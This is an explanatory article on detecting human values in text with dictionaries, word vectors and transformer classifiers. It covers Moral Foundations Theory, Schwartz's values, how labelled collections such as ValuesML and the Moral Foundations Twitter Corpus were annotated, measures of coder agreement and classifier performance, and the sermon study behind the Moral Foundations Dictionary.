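# Detecting human values in written text: dictionaries, word vectors, transformer classifiers and how far to trust them

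## What a value detector is asked to find

Value detection uses software to work out which values a text expresses. In this field, a value is a broad goal that people treat as desirable across many situations, such as security, achievement or tradition. Researchers run value detectors over speeches, news articles, party manifestos and social media posts, usually because there is far more text than anyone could read. *A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis* (Reinig, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 116 papers on the moral side of this work. Of these, 87 aimed to study the values, stances or framing of some person or group, for instance the moral messages in COVID-19 vaccine campaigns. The tools range from programs that count words on a list to large neural networks, and the term "instrument" covers any procedure that turns a text into value scores.

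One of the survey's examples is a tweet by a US legislator. The finance committee had just passed two of the legislator's bills, which would "improve Medicare and Medicaid and help put patients first". (Medicare and Medicaid are public health insurance programmes, mainly for older people and people on low incomes.) There are at least five things to ask about this sentence:

- Does it express a value at all? Probably, though a reader could take it for a plain progress report.
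- Which value? Care for people who need help seems the obvious answer.
- Does it describe something that upholds the value or something that violates it? The bills help patients, so they uphold it. An opponent who wrote that the same bills would leave patients to die would also be appealing to care, but by pointing at harm.
- Who holds the value? The legislator.
- Towards whom? Patients.

Most instruments cover only the first two or three questions, which can leave out important differences. Reinig and colleagues report from earlier work that conservatives and liberals both appeal to care in American arguments about abortion, but conservatives direct it at the unborn and liberals at the women. An instrument that outputs only "care" would not distinguish the two groups.

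Coders can also disagree when they aren't told whose values to label. A Reddit comment in one labelled collection describes the Dutch politician Geert Wilders as "worryingly on the fascist side of things". One trained coder labelled it authority, while two others included equality among their labels. Nobody had told the coders whose values to look for, and Reinig and colleagues suspect that the one who chose authority was recording Wilders's values while the others were recording the commenter's.

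### Moral foundations

A value detector needs a list of values to look for. Text researchers most often use the list from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set out in 2004. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, start from moral intuitions, which are sudden feelings that a person or an act is good or bad, without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Reasoning mostly comes later, when people have to defend the judgement to others. The theory proposes that these intuitions fall into a small number of families, the moral foundations, and that each family grew out of a problem that human ancestors faced over a very long time.

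| Foundation | Virtue and vice poles | Ancestral problem | Some present-day triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | care / harm | protecting children | baby seals, cute cartoon characters |
| Fairness | fairness / cheating | gaining from two-way partnerships | marital fidelity, broken vending machines |
| Loyalty | loyalty / betrayal | holding a coalition together | sports teams, nations |
| Authority | authority / subversion | getting on within a hierarchy | bosses, respected professionals |
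| Sanctity | sanctity / degradation | avoiding infectious disease | immigration, "deviant" sexuality |

A text that scores high on harm, the vice pole of the care foundation, mentions cruelty or suffering, usually without favouring it and very often to condemn it. A writer who condemns cruelty relies on the care foundation as much as one who praises kindness, so some instruments merge the two poles into one label, while others keep them separate. Of the 84 papers in the survey that used the theory, 46% used ten labels (five foundations with two poles each) and 38% used five.

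The remaining papers used other sets of foundations, which the theory permits. Graham and colleagues say they do not know how many foundations there are and expect their list to change. Haidt has proposed liberty as a sixth, with oppression as its vice pole. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used questionnaire data from 25 populations to argue for splitting fairness into equality, which covers equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, which means people getting what their effort or merit has earned. A person can care about both, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. But a detector with a single fairness label will give the same output for a demand that everyone receive the same and a demand that hard workers receive more. The names also vary, with many datasets using "purity" for sanctity.

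Care and fairness are called the individualising foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are called the binding foundations because they hold groups together. On questionnaires, American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualising foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones. Atari and colleagues describe this finding as well replicated, and it is part of the theory's appeal to political researchers. The questionnaire results don't show whether the same pattern appears in what people write. The theory is a way to sort the moral judgements people make, not to decide which are correct.

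### Schwartz's circle of values

The other list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 identified ten basic values. He defines them as goals that matter across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and guide how people choose and judge. Schwartz (2022) contrasts them with norms and attitudes, which usually concern a specific action or object. For example, support for a Medicare bill is an attitude, and a detector has to infer the value, or goal, behind it, often from wording that contains few clues.

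The theory also describes how the values relate to each other. Acting on one value tends to serve some values and get in the way of others. Defying an authority, for example, fits with self-direction and stimulation but clashes with conformity. Schwartz therefore arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. The circle has two broad oppositions: openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement.

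The circle is supposed to be continuous, like a colour wheel, so the divisions between values are partly a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it more finely, into 19 values, and tested the result with 6,059 people in ten countries.

| Basic value | Goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | thought; action |
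| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | stimulation |
| Hedonism | pleasure | hedonism |
| Achievement | success by social standards | achievement |
| Power | status, control of people and resources | dominance; resources; face (guarding one's public image) |
| Security | safety and stability | personal; societal |
| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking norms | rules; interpersonal |
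| Tradition | keeping cultural and religious customs | tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | welfare of people close to oneself | caring; dependability |
| Universalism | welfare of all people and of nature | concern; nature; tolerance |

Two placements in the table are approximate. In the refined theory, face lies on the border between power and security, and humility lies on the border between conservation and self-transcendence.

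Schwartz and colleagues show why the finer division can be useful with an example from Italy, Spain and Germany. Concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal security did not predict it at all. A single security score would have hidden this difference. However, the finer division requires a coder or program to separate adjacent goals on a continuum, and even the researchers who developed the theory were unsure where some of them belong. For example, universalism–nature moved to a different part of the circle in more than half of the samples that had answered one of the older questionnaires. Anyone who wants broader categories can merge neighbours and return to the ten values or the four larger groups.

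### Intuitions about right and wrong, and general goals

Schwartz's theory of values and moral foundations theory differ, although they overlap enough that researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of news articles and party manifestos in nine languages with value labels by experts, describes Schwartz's values as abstract goals that guide people in every context, and moral foundations as intuitions about particular domains that typically arise when somebody perceives a violation. Schwartz's list therefore includes goals that aren't especially moral, such as pleasure, success and novelty. In one labelled dataset, human coders assigned the value "achievement" to an argument that women are better managers because they are good at managing their time. A moral foundations instrument should probably assign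 no label to that argument.

Even where both theories apply, their labels don't match one to one. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, illustrate the authority foundation with the post "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation". In Schwartz's terms, that could be tradition, conformity or both. The care foundation resembles benevolence, but benevolence concerns people close to oneself, while care extends to the suffering of strangers and of animals such as baby seals. The patients in the legislator's tweet would more likely fall under universalism–concern.

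Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Basic value orientations and moral foundations*, compared values and moral foundations directly, using 924 participants' ratings of themselves and ratings by people who knew them. The researchers expected conservation to line up with the binding foundations and self-transcendence with the individualising ones. Conservation and the binding foundations converged only in part. Self-transcendence and the individualising foundations were structurally distinct, although twin data pointed to a genetic link. These findings are about people rather than texts, but they suggest that "care" scores may not convert well into "benevolence" scores.

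Each theory also has its own way of recording whether a text upholds or violates a value. Moral Foundations Theory gives each foundation two poles, one for upholding it and one for violating it. The ValuesML coders marked each value as attained, constrained or ambiguous. They would mark universalism as attained in a text that presents a policy as securing freedom and democracy, and security as constrained in one that presents the same policy as a threat to public safety.

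Scharfbillig and colleagues argue for using Schwartz's theory to compare countries because its structure has held up in over 80 of them, while the evidence for moral foundations is more mixed. They were justifying their own choice, but Atari and colleagues, who include two founders of Moral Foundations Theory, also concede that scores from their older questionnaire could not safely support comparisons between societies. Scharfbillig and colleagues do, however, consider moral foundations well suited to analysing moralised rhetoric.

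### What goes in and what comes out

An instrument also needs a unit of analysis, the stretch of text that gets its own scores. In the survey, 77 papers scored whole documents, 18 scored segments (passages that are neither single words nor sentences), 14 scored single words and 9 scored sentences. Another 9 used frames, which record the holder or target of a value along with the value. Most of the whole documents were tweets and Reddit posts, which are usually short.

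The result depends on whether the text is scored by document or by sentence. If two sentences in a 40-sentence news article appeal to security, document scoring marks the whole article as expressing security, while sentence scoring finds security in 5% of its sentences. Both results are correct, but someone who compares document scores for one newspaper with sentence scores for another will find a difference even if the two papers express security equally often.

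Whatever the unit, a text can appeal to several values at once or to none. Most recent work therefore treats the task as multi-label classification. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of resources for classifying morals and values, defines this as assigning none, one or more labels to each text. In multiclass classification, by contrast, every text gets exactly one label. In practice, a multi-label classifier produces one score per label and assigns the labels whose scores reach a threshold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the legislator's tweet scores 0.81 for care, 0.34 for fairness and under 0.15 for everything else. For the same text and model, a threshold of 0.5 gives care alone, while a threshold of 0.3 gives both care and fairness.

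### Why accuracy misleads

Researchers test a value detector by comparing its decisions with labels that people have assigned. People often disagree about those labels, which limits what the comparison can show. Accuracy, the share of decisions that match the labels, is nearly useless for values because most values are absent from most sentences, so a detector that always answered "absent" would still be right most of the time. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) describes value signals in text as "often indirect, sparse, and diffuse".

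Suppose 50 out of 1,000 sentences express security, and consider three programs.

| Program | Sentences flagged | Correct flags | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never assigns the label | 0 | 0 | 95% | none (no flags) | 0 | 0 |
| Always assigns the label | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Makes a real attempt | 60 | 30 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really carry the label, here 30 out of 60. Recall is the share of sentences with the label that the program flagged, here 30 out of 50. F1 is their harmonic mean:

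F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of precision and recall, so a program can't get a good F1 by flagging everything. The program that never assigns the label and the real attempt, with 30 false alarms and 20 misses, are both 95% accurate. The real attempt has the higher F1 because the other program finds none of the texts that should have the label.

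F1 can also mislead, because it depends on how common the label is. If half of all sentences carried the label, a program that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.67. The 0.55 in the table is for a label that one sentence in twenty carries, so it is a much better result than it looks.

Macro F1, the unweighted average of each label's F1, is the usual summary of performance across several labels. An F1 of 0.70 for care and 0.30 for sanctity gives a macro F1 of 0.50, even if care is ten times as common. Rare values therefore count as much as common ones, but a few sentences about a rare value can noticeably change the score. If the test set contains only ten sentences about sanctity, one lucky guess raises recall for sanctity by 0.10.

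AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the instrument gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with the label than to a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUC ignores how rare the label is, an instrument with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. In the example above, a classifier with an AUC of 0.90 might catch 40 of the 50 security sentences while also flagging 152 of the other 950, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong. AUC is the better guide for ranking texts or for comparing instruments whose scores run on different scales. Someone who wants to count how many sentences in a manifesto express security needs precision and recall at the threshold they will use.

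### The order in which methods appeared

The earliest instruments use a hand-made list of words for each value and count how often those words occur in a text. The best known is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009 to compare sermons from liberal and conservative churches. Later researchers trained classifiers on labelled texts, at first using hand-chosen features such as word frequencies.

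Word vectors made detectors less dependent on exact word matches. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from a large body of text, adjusting them until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The vector for "nurse" is then nearer to the one for "doctor" than to the one for "gravel". The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A detector can use this measure to give partial credit for "compassionate" when its list contains only "kind". But this older method gives each word only one vector, so "order" has the same numbers in a sentence about policing as in one about food orders.

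A transformer is a neural network that removes this limit by computing a new vector for a word each time it occurs. Each layer updates every word's vector with information from the other words in the passage, using weights computed for that passage (this is called attention). After several layers, the two uses of "order" have quite different vectors. Developers first train the network on enormous amounts of unlabelled text, typically by making it predict missing or upcoming words. Researchers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts with value labels until it produces a usable score for each label. Large language models are transformers big enough that a user can often skip the fine-tuning and ask for the labels in a prompt.

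Older methods have mostly stayed in use as newer ones have appeared. Reinig and colleagues counted 29 papers that fine-tuned transformers, 25 that used dictionaries or rules, 18 that used hand-chosen features, 14 that prompted large language models and 8 that used neural networks built on word vectors. Dictionaries were also among the most common choices in the 65 papers that applied an instrument to a question about society. The survey covers 2014 to 2023, and 65 of its 116 papers date from 2022 or 2023, so its count of prompting papers in particular is an early one. Moral Foundations Theory appears in 84 papers and Schwartz's theory in only a handful. However, Reinig and colleagues left the word "value" out of their searches because it returned hundreds of thousands of hits, so they will have missed some of the work on Schwartz's values.

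## Labelling texts by hand

F1 and AUC compare a detector's output with labels assigned by people, called coders or annotators, so researchers need those labels before they can test any method. If the coders tend to overlook appeals to tradition, a program that overlooks them too will score better than one that finds them. Most modern detectors also learn from hand-labelled texts, so they pick up the coders' habits.

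### How the ValuesML project did it

The ValuesML project used Schwartz's 19 refined values and described each step of its procedure. Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited 66 annotators, 21 curators and nine language leads, all with research experience in values. The work ran from May 2023 to April 2024.

For most of the nine languages, the team first drew 32,500 random news articles, kept those on topics such as immigration, health and defence, and sampled about 600 of them. The language lead then chose up to 300 that looked likely to express a value. This saved the experts' time, since a random sample would have contained many market reports and sports results, and earlier research had found identifiable values in only about a third of texts. The team also took excerpts from the manifestos of 70 parties.

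The coders then trained by studying a guide to the 19 values and practising on flashcards. Each card showed a sentence and several candidate values, and the coder had to pick the dominant one. The English set had 238 cards in four levels of difficulty. The team rewrote or dropped cards when it couldn't agree on the answer, so the practice sentences were probably clearer than the real ones. Finally, all the coders labelled the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and discussed where their labels differed.

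In the main phase, coders highlighted each span of text, usually up to a sentence long, that expressed a value, and then chose a value for it. When several seemed possible, they were to choose the one the text expressed most directly over one a reader could only infer. They could give a span two values if both were clearly present.

Annotators needed extra rules to tell neighbouring values apart. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the page of a competition that used the data, lists some of them. A text about preventing dangers to society falls under security–societal, while a text about helping vulnerable people out of empathy or a sense of justice falls under universalism–concern. Words such as "budget" and "costs" count as power–resources only when money is an important part of the reasoning. Such rules don't settle every case. Two experts disagreed about a sentence on getting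 more qualified bus drivers so that children reach school safely. One labelled it universalism–concern and the other security–societal.

Coders also marked each value as attained or constrained. The released data has two columns for each value, with a 1 in whichever applies and 0.5 in both if the coders couldn't tell. The guidelines favoured "attained" in ambiguous cases, which may partly explain why attained labels outnumber constrained ones overall. Security is the exception, perhaps because political texts often invoke it by describing threats.

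The last step was curation. Two experts had read 82% of the texts, and only one had read another 12%. If two experts had marked the same span the same way, their label stood. If nobody had marked a passage, it counted as expressing no value. In all other cases a curator chose a label, adjusted the span or deleted it, following the guidelines and earlier decisions. This makes the labels more consistent, but Scharfbillig and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour the curators' own readings.

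The finished collection has 2,648 texts and 74,231 sentences. Most sentences are labelled with one value or none, partly because of the rule about dominant values. A model trained on this data will therefore learn that values seldom occur together, whether or not that is true of political writing.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between coders is the share of decisions on which they match. Like accuracy, it can be misleadingly high when few sentences are moral. If two coders read the same 100 sentences and each mark 10 as moral, but only four sentences are on both lists, they still match on 88 decisions, 84 of which are sentences that neither marked.

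| | Coder B marks it | Coder B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A marks it** | 4 | 6 |
| **Coder A does not** | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 sentences, which sounds good. But two people who each marked 10 sentences at random would agree on about 82, because both would skip 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and both would mark 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

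kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative number means worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders and with texts that some coders skipped. In this example, alpha is 0.34.

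The example also shows how disagreement between people affects programs' scores. If coder A's marks were the correct answers, coder B's precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.40. A program with an F1 of 0.40 against coder A would therefore do as well as a second person. It could score higher against the combined labels of several coders, because combining them removes some individual quirks.

For ValuesML, Scharfbillig and colleagues report an alpha before curation of 0.546 for the ten basic values and 0.486 for the 19 refined ones, both below the commonly cited minimum of 0.667. With 19 values, alpha ranged from 0.34 in the German group to 0.68 in the Greek group. Different people read different articles in each language, so the difference does not show that values are harder to find in German. Merging the 19 values into ten raised the overall alpha by only 0.06, which suggests that many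 disagreements were between different basic values.

These figures use only spans that two experts had both marked, with at least half of the words in common. They measure how far the experts chose the same value for the same passage, but leave out cases where one expert saw a value and the other saw none.

### Tweets, Reddit comments and arguments

Much of the work on moral foundations relies on the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, which Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues released in 2020. It contains 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US presidential election. Thirteen trained undergraduates labelled the tweets, with at least three reading each one.

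The students first decided whether a tweet had any moral content. If it did, they chose the virtue or vice pole that fitted best and added any others that applied. Each pole came with a few typical words, such as "betray" and "abandon" for betrayal. They were to stay close to the text and guess at the writer's intentions only when they had strong grounds, but not to read too literally. The coding guide includes the example "I am going to MURDER THAT DOG, it is just TOO CUTE", which mentions killing but isn't really an appeal to the care foundation.

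Hoover and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two coders. Across all labels it ranged from 0.16 for tweets about All Lives Matter to 0.38 for tweets about Black Lives Matter. (The column for the whole collection in their table repeats the Hurricane Sandy figures in every row, presumably by mistake, so the figures for individual subjects are safer to use.)

They argue that kappa is hard to interpret when labels are rare, and report an adjusted version called PABAK, on which agreement looks "reasonably high". For two coders and a yes-or-no label, PABAK is 2 × observed agreement − 1. The two coders in the example above have a PABAK of 0.76, compared with a kappa of 0.33. If they had shared only one sentence, as chance predicts, kappa would be 0 but PABAK would still be 0.64, because most of their agreement is on sentences that neither marked. In the tweets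 about the Baltimore protests, the authority label had a PABAK of 0.85 and a kappa of −0.01. Kappa is the better guide for anyone who wants to find the tweets that appeal to authority.

The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus is a similar collection of 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). At least three trained coders labelled each comment, using eight categories that include equality and proportionality in place of fairness.

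Before ValuesML, the main collection of texts labelled with Schwartz's values came from ValueEval'23, a competition on finding the values behind short arguments. Its organisers used crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. According to *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), three workers read each argument and answered a yes-or-no question about each of 54 detailed values, which the organisers later grouped into broader categories. This produced 774,360 answers for the 4,780 arguments new to that edition. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), a paper on predicting disagreement in this data, adds that workers spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each argument and had to select between one and five values. The students who labelled tweets, by contrast, could answer that a text expressed no value.

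### Whether a text is moral at all

Reinig and colleagues compared the annotator agreement that 14 projects reported. About half of the figures were below 0.5. The projects used different labels and measures, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but those with high agreement used texts that had already been filtered for moral language. One project reached a kappa of 0.79 on tweets by members of the US Congress about abortion, guns and other heated subjects. Another reached 0.74 on 110 Facebook advertisements about COVID-19 vaccines. Reinig and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a text is moral is harder than choosing its moral foundation.

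In *Detecting and Understanding Moral Biases in News* (2020), Shahid, Di Eugenio and colleagues had three undergraduates label 400 news articles sentence by sentence. After a first round, the researchers discarded all the labels and revised their detailed manual. They added a list of keywords for guidance and a separate first step in which the students decided whether a sentence was moral at all. Agreement on that step was still no better than chance (alpha = −0.03). But when at least two students agreed that a sentence was moral, alpha for the type of moral appeal was 0.85.

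That contrast is subject to a selection effect. Fewer than 3% of the sentences had any moral label, and the ones that two students noticed independently were probably the clearest. The 0.85 doesn't measure how well the students would have agreed on the type of appeal in less obvious sentences.

Coders in other projects also found it hard to choose a label. Weber, Mangus and colleagues (2018), in *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*, asked students to name the main moral foundation of whole news articles. In one typical pair of highly trained coders, both named a foundation for 126 articles but chose the same one for only 53. The ValuesML experts often chose different values for the same passage. Hoover and colleagues found that coders agreed far less about which foundation was dominant than about whether a given one was present, so they advise against asking for a dominant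 one. Agreement was low even though they had chosen both topics and tweets for their moral content, so this filtering is not enough to make coders agree.

The diagnosis by Reinig and colleagues therefore seems most convincing for short texts and a small set of moral foundations. When people label whole articles, or choose among 19 overlapping values, they also disagree about the label.

### Coders who answer different questions

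Some disagreements arise because coders are looking for different things. In the Reddit corpus, one coder labelled the comment about Geert Wilders with the politician's apparent values, while others labelled it with the commenter's. Reinig and colleagues give a second example from the same corpus, in which a commenter calls the American politician Bernie Sanders racist and says they naturally think the same of supporters of Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader. One coder chose equality, another chose equality, care and purity, and the third chose loyalty and authority. Together they used five of the six available foundations, and only equality was chosen more than once. Reinig and colleagues suspect that the coders were partly responding to single words, with "racist" suggesting equality and "supporters" suggesting loyalty.

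They propose two remedies. The first is to record who holds a value and towards whom, as well as the value itself. A coder could then enter authority for Wilders and equality for the commenter, and the two labels would no longer conflict. The second is to give coders fuller instructions. Only 22 of the 54 projects that released a dataset or similar resource had published their guidelines, and about half of those were no longer than a page.

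Labelling the holder lets researchers separate a politician's values from a critic's, which makes the data more useful even if agreement stays the same. It is less certain that it raises agreement, because the recommendation rests on examples like these, and coders who have to identify a holder and a target have more decisions to disagree about.

The evidence for longer instructions is weaker. Students in Shahid and colleagues' study had a detailed manual but still couldn't agree on which sentences were moral. Weber and colleagues compared students who had an hour of online training with students who had also taken a year-long seminar with weekly practice. The average kappa for an article's main foundation was 0.13 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. Expertise seems to help somewhat more. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts' alpha was about 0.1 higher than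 non-experts'.

### Disagreement worth keeping

Several researchers object to treating all disagreement between coders as error. Hoover and colleagues give the example of a post that says "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." If the writer is a secular liberal, the complaint is probably about women's rights, and so about fairness. If the writer is a conservative Christian, it is more likely about purity. The post doesn't contain enough information to decide, and no coding manual can supply it. If coders all gave the same answer, that would only show they had learned the same convention. Hoover and colleagues therefore want training to give coders shared concepts but to "stop short of fabricating agreement".

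Weber and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct label. Because moral intuitions differ between people, they think researchers should also measure the spread of answers. They suspect that some earlier studies reported high agreement because the coders had trained together for months and adapted to each other. In their later studies, they had hundreds of briefly trained people highlight moral passages, and this material then went into a dictionary.

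If coders disagree because of real differences between people, their agreement should depend on who they are. Weber and colleagues tested this on nearly 10,000 pairs of coders. Pairs with similar political attitudes agreed more often, and pairs agreed less on articles with a more varied vocabulary. But all the measures together explained only about 6% of the variation in agreement. Some disagreement is systematic, and carelessness or differing ideas of the task could account for much of the rest.

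The two sides can be partly reconciled. A clearer question would have removed the confusion over Wilders, but the abortion post is ambiguous in itself. A project can fix its instructions first and then keep the disagreements that remain.

### Merging the votes

Most programs need one answer per text and label, so researchers have to combine the coders' answers in one of several ways.

| Collection | Coders | Rule for the final label |
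|---|---|---|
| ValuesML | values researchers, usually two per text | a curator settles disagreements |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | trained students, at least three per tweet | present if at least half chose it |
| ValueEval'23 | crowd workers, three per argument | a statistical model weights the votes |
| News articles with crowd highlights | 557 crowd workers | present if anyone chose it |

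The rule for tweets keeps a label even when the coders' vote is tied. Most of the election tweets had four coders, and for 61% of the labels kept on those tweets, only two of the four had chosen the label. A program trained on the result can't distinguish these labels from unanimous ones.

ValueEval'23 used the MACE model, which estimates each worker's reliability from how often they agree with others and gives reliable workers more weight. Weighting workers this way works well against careless work but is less suitable for real differences of opinion, because someone with a consistent minority view can look unreliable. The organisers also checked 727 arguments by hand after using MACE, including those on which it was undecided.

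The most inclusive rule comes from *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), which reused the crowd's highlights in news articles. It counted a sentence as expressing a foundation if even one person had highlighted any part of it for that foundation. A sentence that only one of three coders marks gets a label under this rule but not under majority voting. Programs trained on the two kinds of labels will flag very different numbers of sentences, even if they learn equally well.

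Researchers can instead keep every vote. A tweet that two of four coders labelled "care" then has a score of 0.5, and a program can learn to predict that share. If the project recorded who the coders were, researchers can also check whether particular groups saw the text differently. Hoover and colleagues published each coder's politics and moral questionnaire scores for this purpose. Keeping the votes takes almost no extra work, and anyone who needs a majority label can still calculate it.

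### Whose judgement the labels reflect

The coders are rarely typical of the people whose texts they read. Of the 13 students who labelled the tweets, ten described themselves as liberal to some degree, two as conservative and one as moderate. They averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 5. Five graduate students labelled *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset for testing how language models explain hate speech. They were also more liberal than average and came from richer households. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?*, the people who labelled the ValueEval'23 arguments all had a Western background, although some of the arguments came from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of early Islamic sermons and letters.

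Coders who care little about purity might overlook appeals to it, or might notice them more readily because they seem strange. The direct evidence is limited but fairly reassuring. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared experts' own values with the labels those experts assigned and found only weak, unsystematic associations. But the experts were trained researchers who followed detailed rules, so the result may not hold for students or crowd workers.

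### What happens when the texts were chosen for their values

Almost all of these collections contain more moral language than ordinary text. For each subject in the Twitter corpus, Hoover and colleagues used a word-vector method to score all the available tweets, then took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten poles and another 500 with scores near zero. Coders judged only about a fifth of the resulting Hurricane Sandy tweets nonmoral by majority vote. Selecting texts beforehand saves coders' time, as it did for ValuesML, but it affects any model trained on them and later applied to ordinary text.

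Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a classifier finds 80% of the texts that express care and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. Its performance on 1,000 texts depends heavily on how many of them express care.

| | Selected texts | Ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that express care | 300 | 30 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 24 |
| False alarms | 70 | 97 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Share of texts flagged | 31% | 12% |

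Both columns use the same classifier. Its estimate of how common care is (31%) is almost exactly right on the selected texts. On the ordinary texts, its estimate is four times the true share, and four out of five flags are wrong. In practice, the rate of false alarms would probably change as well. It could fall, because sports results are easy to recognise as nonmoral, or rise, because ordinary text contains subjects and expressions that were not in the model's training data.

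Selecting tweets with word vectors favours those whose words resemble a list of typical moral words, so coders are less likely to see tweets that make a moral point in unusual or indirect language. The labelled collection then contains few such tweets to train a model on, and too few to test how many the model would miss.

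## Counting words from value dictionaries

The oldest value detectors count words from a value dictionary, which is a set of word lists, one for each value or pole. They don't learn from labelled texts.

### The calculation

A dictionary program works in four steps:

1. Split the text into words. English puts spaces between words but Japanese doesn't, so Japanese text first needs a program that finds the boundaries.
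2. Compare each word with every entry on every list. Some entries are whole words, such as "law". Others are stems with an asterisk, which match any word that begins with those letters. The stem "abuse*" matches "abused" and "abuser" but misses "abusive", which has an "i" where the stem has its final "e".
3. Add one to a list's count for each match. If a word is on two lists, both counts go up.
4. Divide each count by the number of words in the text.

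The score for a list is therefore:

score = 100 × words that match the list / all words in the text

The sentence "The new law will not protect families" has seven words, and three of them are in the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD).

| Word | List | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| law | authority (virtue) | 1/7 = 14.3% |
| protect | care (virtue) | 1/7 = 14.3% |
| families | loyalty (virtue) | 1/7 = 14.3% |
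| the, new, will, not | none | 0 |

The sentence scores 14.3% each for authority, care and loyalty, and zero for fairness and sanctity. Deleting "not" reverses its meaning, but the same three words still match. The three scores rise to 16.7% only because the sentence is one word shorter. Scores this high are typical of very short texts. In longer texts, the score for a single foundation is often below 1%.

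### The sermon study

Graham, Haidt and Nosek made the MFD for use with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words by category and accepts users' own word lists. They wanted to know whether the political differences they had found in questionnaires also appeared in what people say to each other.

To build the lists, Graham and five assistants first collected as many synonyms, antonyms and associations as they could for the core ideas of each foundation, using thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. Graham and Haidt then deleted words that seemed too distant from the foundation or whose main meaning wasn't moral. They removed "just", for example, because it more often means "only" than "fair". They finished the lists before reading any of the sermons, so they could not have chosen words to suit the result.

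The researchers first looked at speeches from the Republican and Democratic conventions, but these were so full of policy proposals and appeals to the political centre that word counts could not pick out distinctive moral content. They then turned to 69 sermons from Unitarian Universalist churches, which are very liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are very conservative. The first two columns of figures below give the share of all words that matched each foundation's lists, with virtue and vice words combined.

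| Foundation | Unitarian, words | Baptist, words | Unitarian, in context | Baptist, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44% | 0.26% | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52% | 0.22% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 0.46% | 0.98% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Sanctity | 0.25% | 0.64% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The word counts matched the prediction for four foundations. Unitarians used more words for care and fairness, and Baptists used more for authority and sanctity. But Unitarians used more than twice as many loyalty words as Baptists, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

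To check how the preachers had used the words, they then took the 23 dictionary entries that contributed most to the differences and copied out all 3,281 uses, each with two or three sentences of context. Raters who didn't know which church a passage came from scored it 1 if it supported the foundation, −1 if it rejected the foundation and 0 if it was unclear or irrelevant. The last two columns of the table show the average scores. Unitarians had often used "group" and "individual" while arguing against group loyalty. One had told the congregation not to let any church or government authority decide what they believed, and the word count had included that sentence under authority. With the context included, all five foundations fitted the prediction.

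The loyalty result therefore depended on human readers, and counting words alone gave the opposite result. The corrected figures also rest on very few dictionary entries. For care, the raters judged only "war" and words beginning with "violen", and for fairness only "justice" and words beginning with "justifi". Some passages must also have been easy to identify as Unitarian or Baptist. Most of the 78 Unitarian uses of "war" referred to Iraq, while none of the 18 Baptist uses did. The Baptist uses tended to be about a war between heaven and hell.

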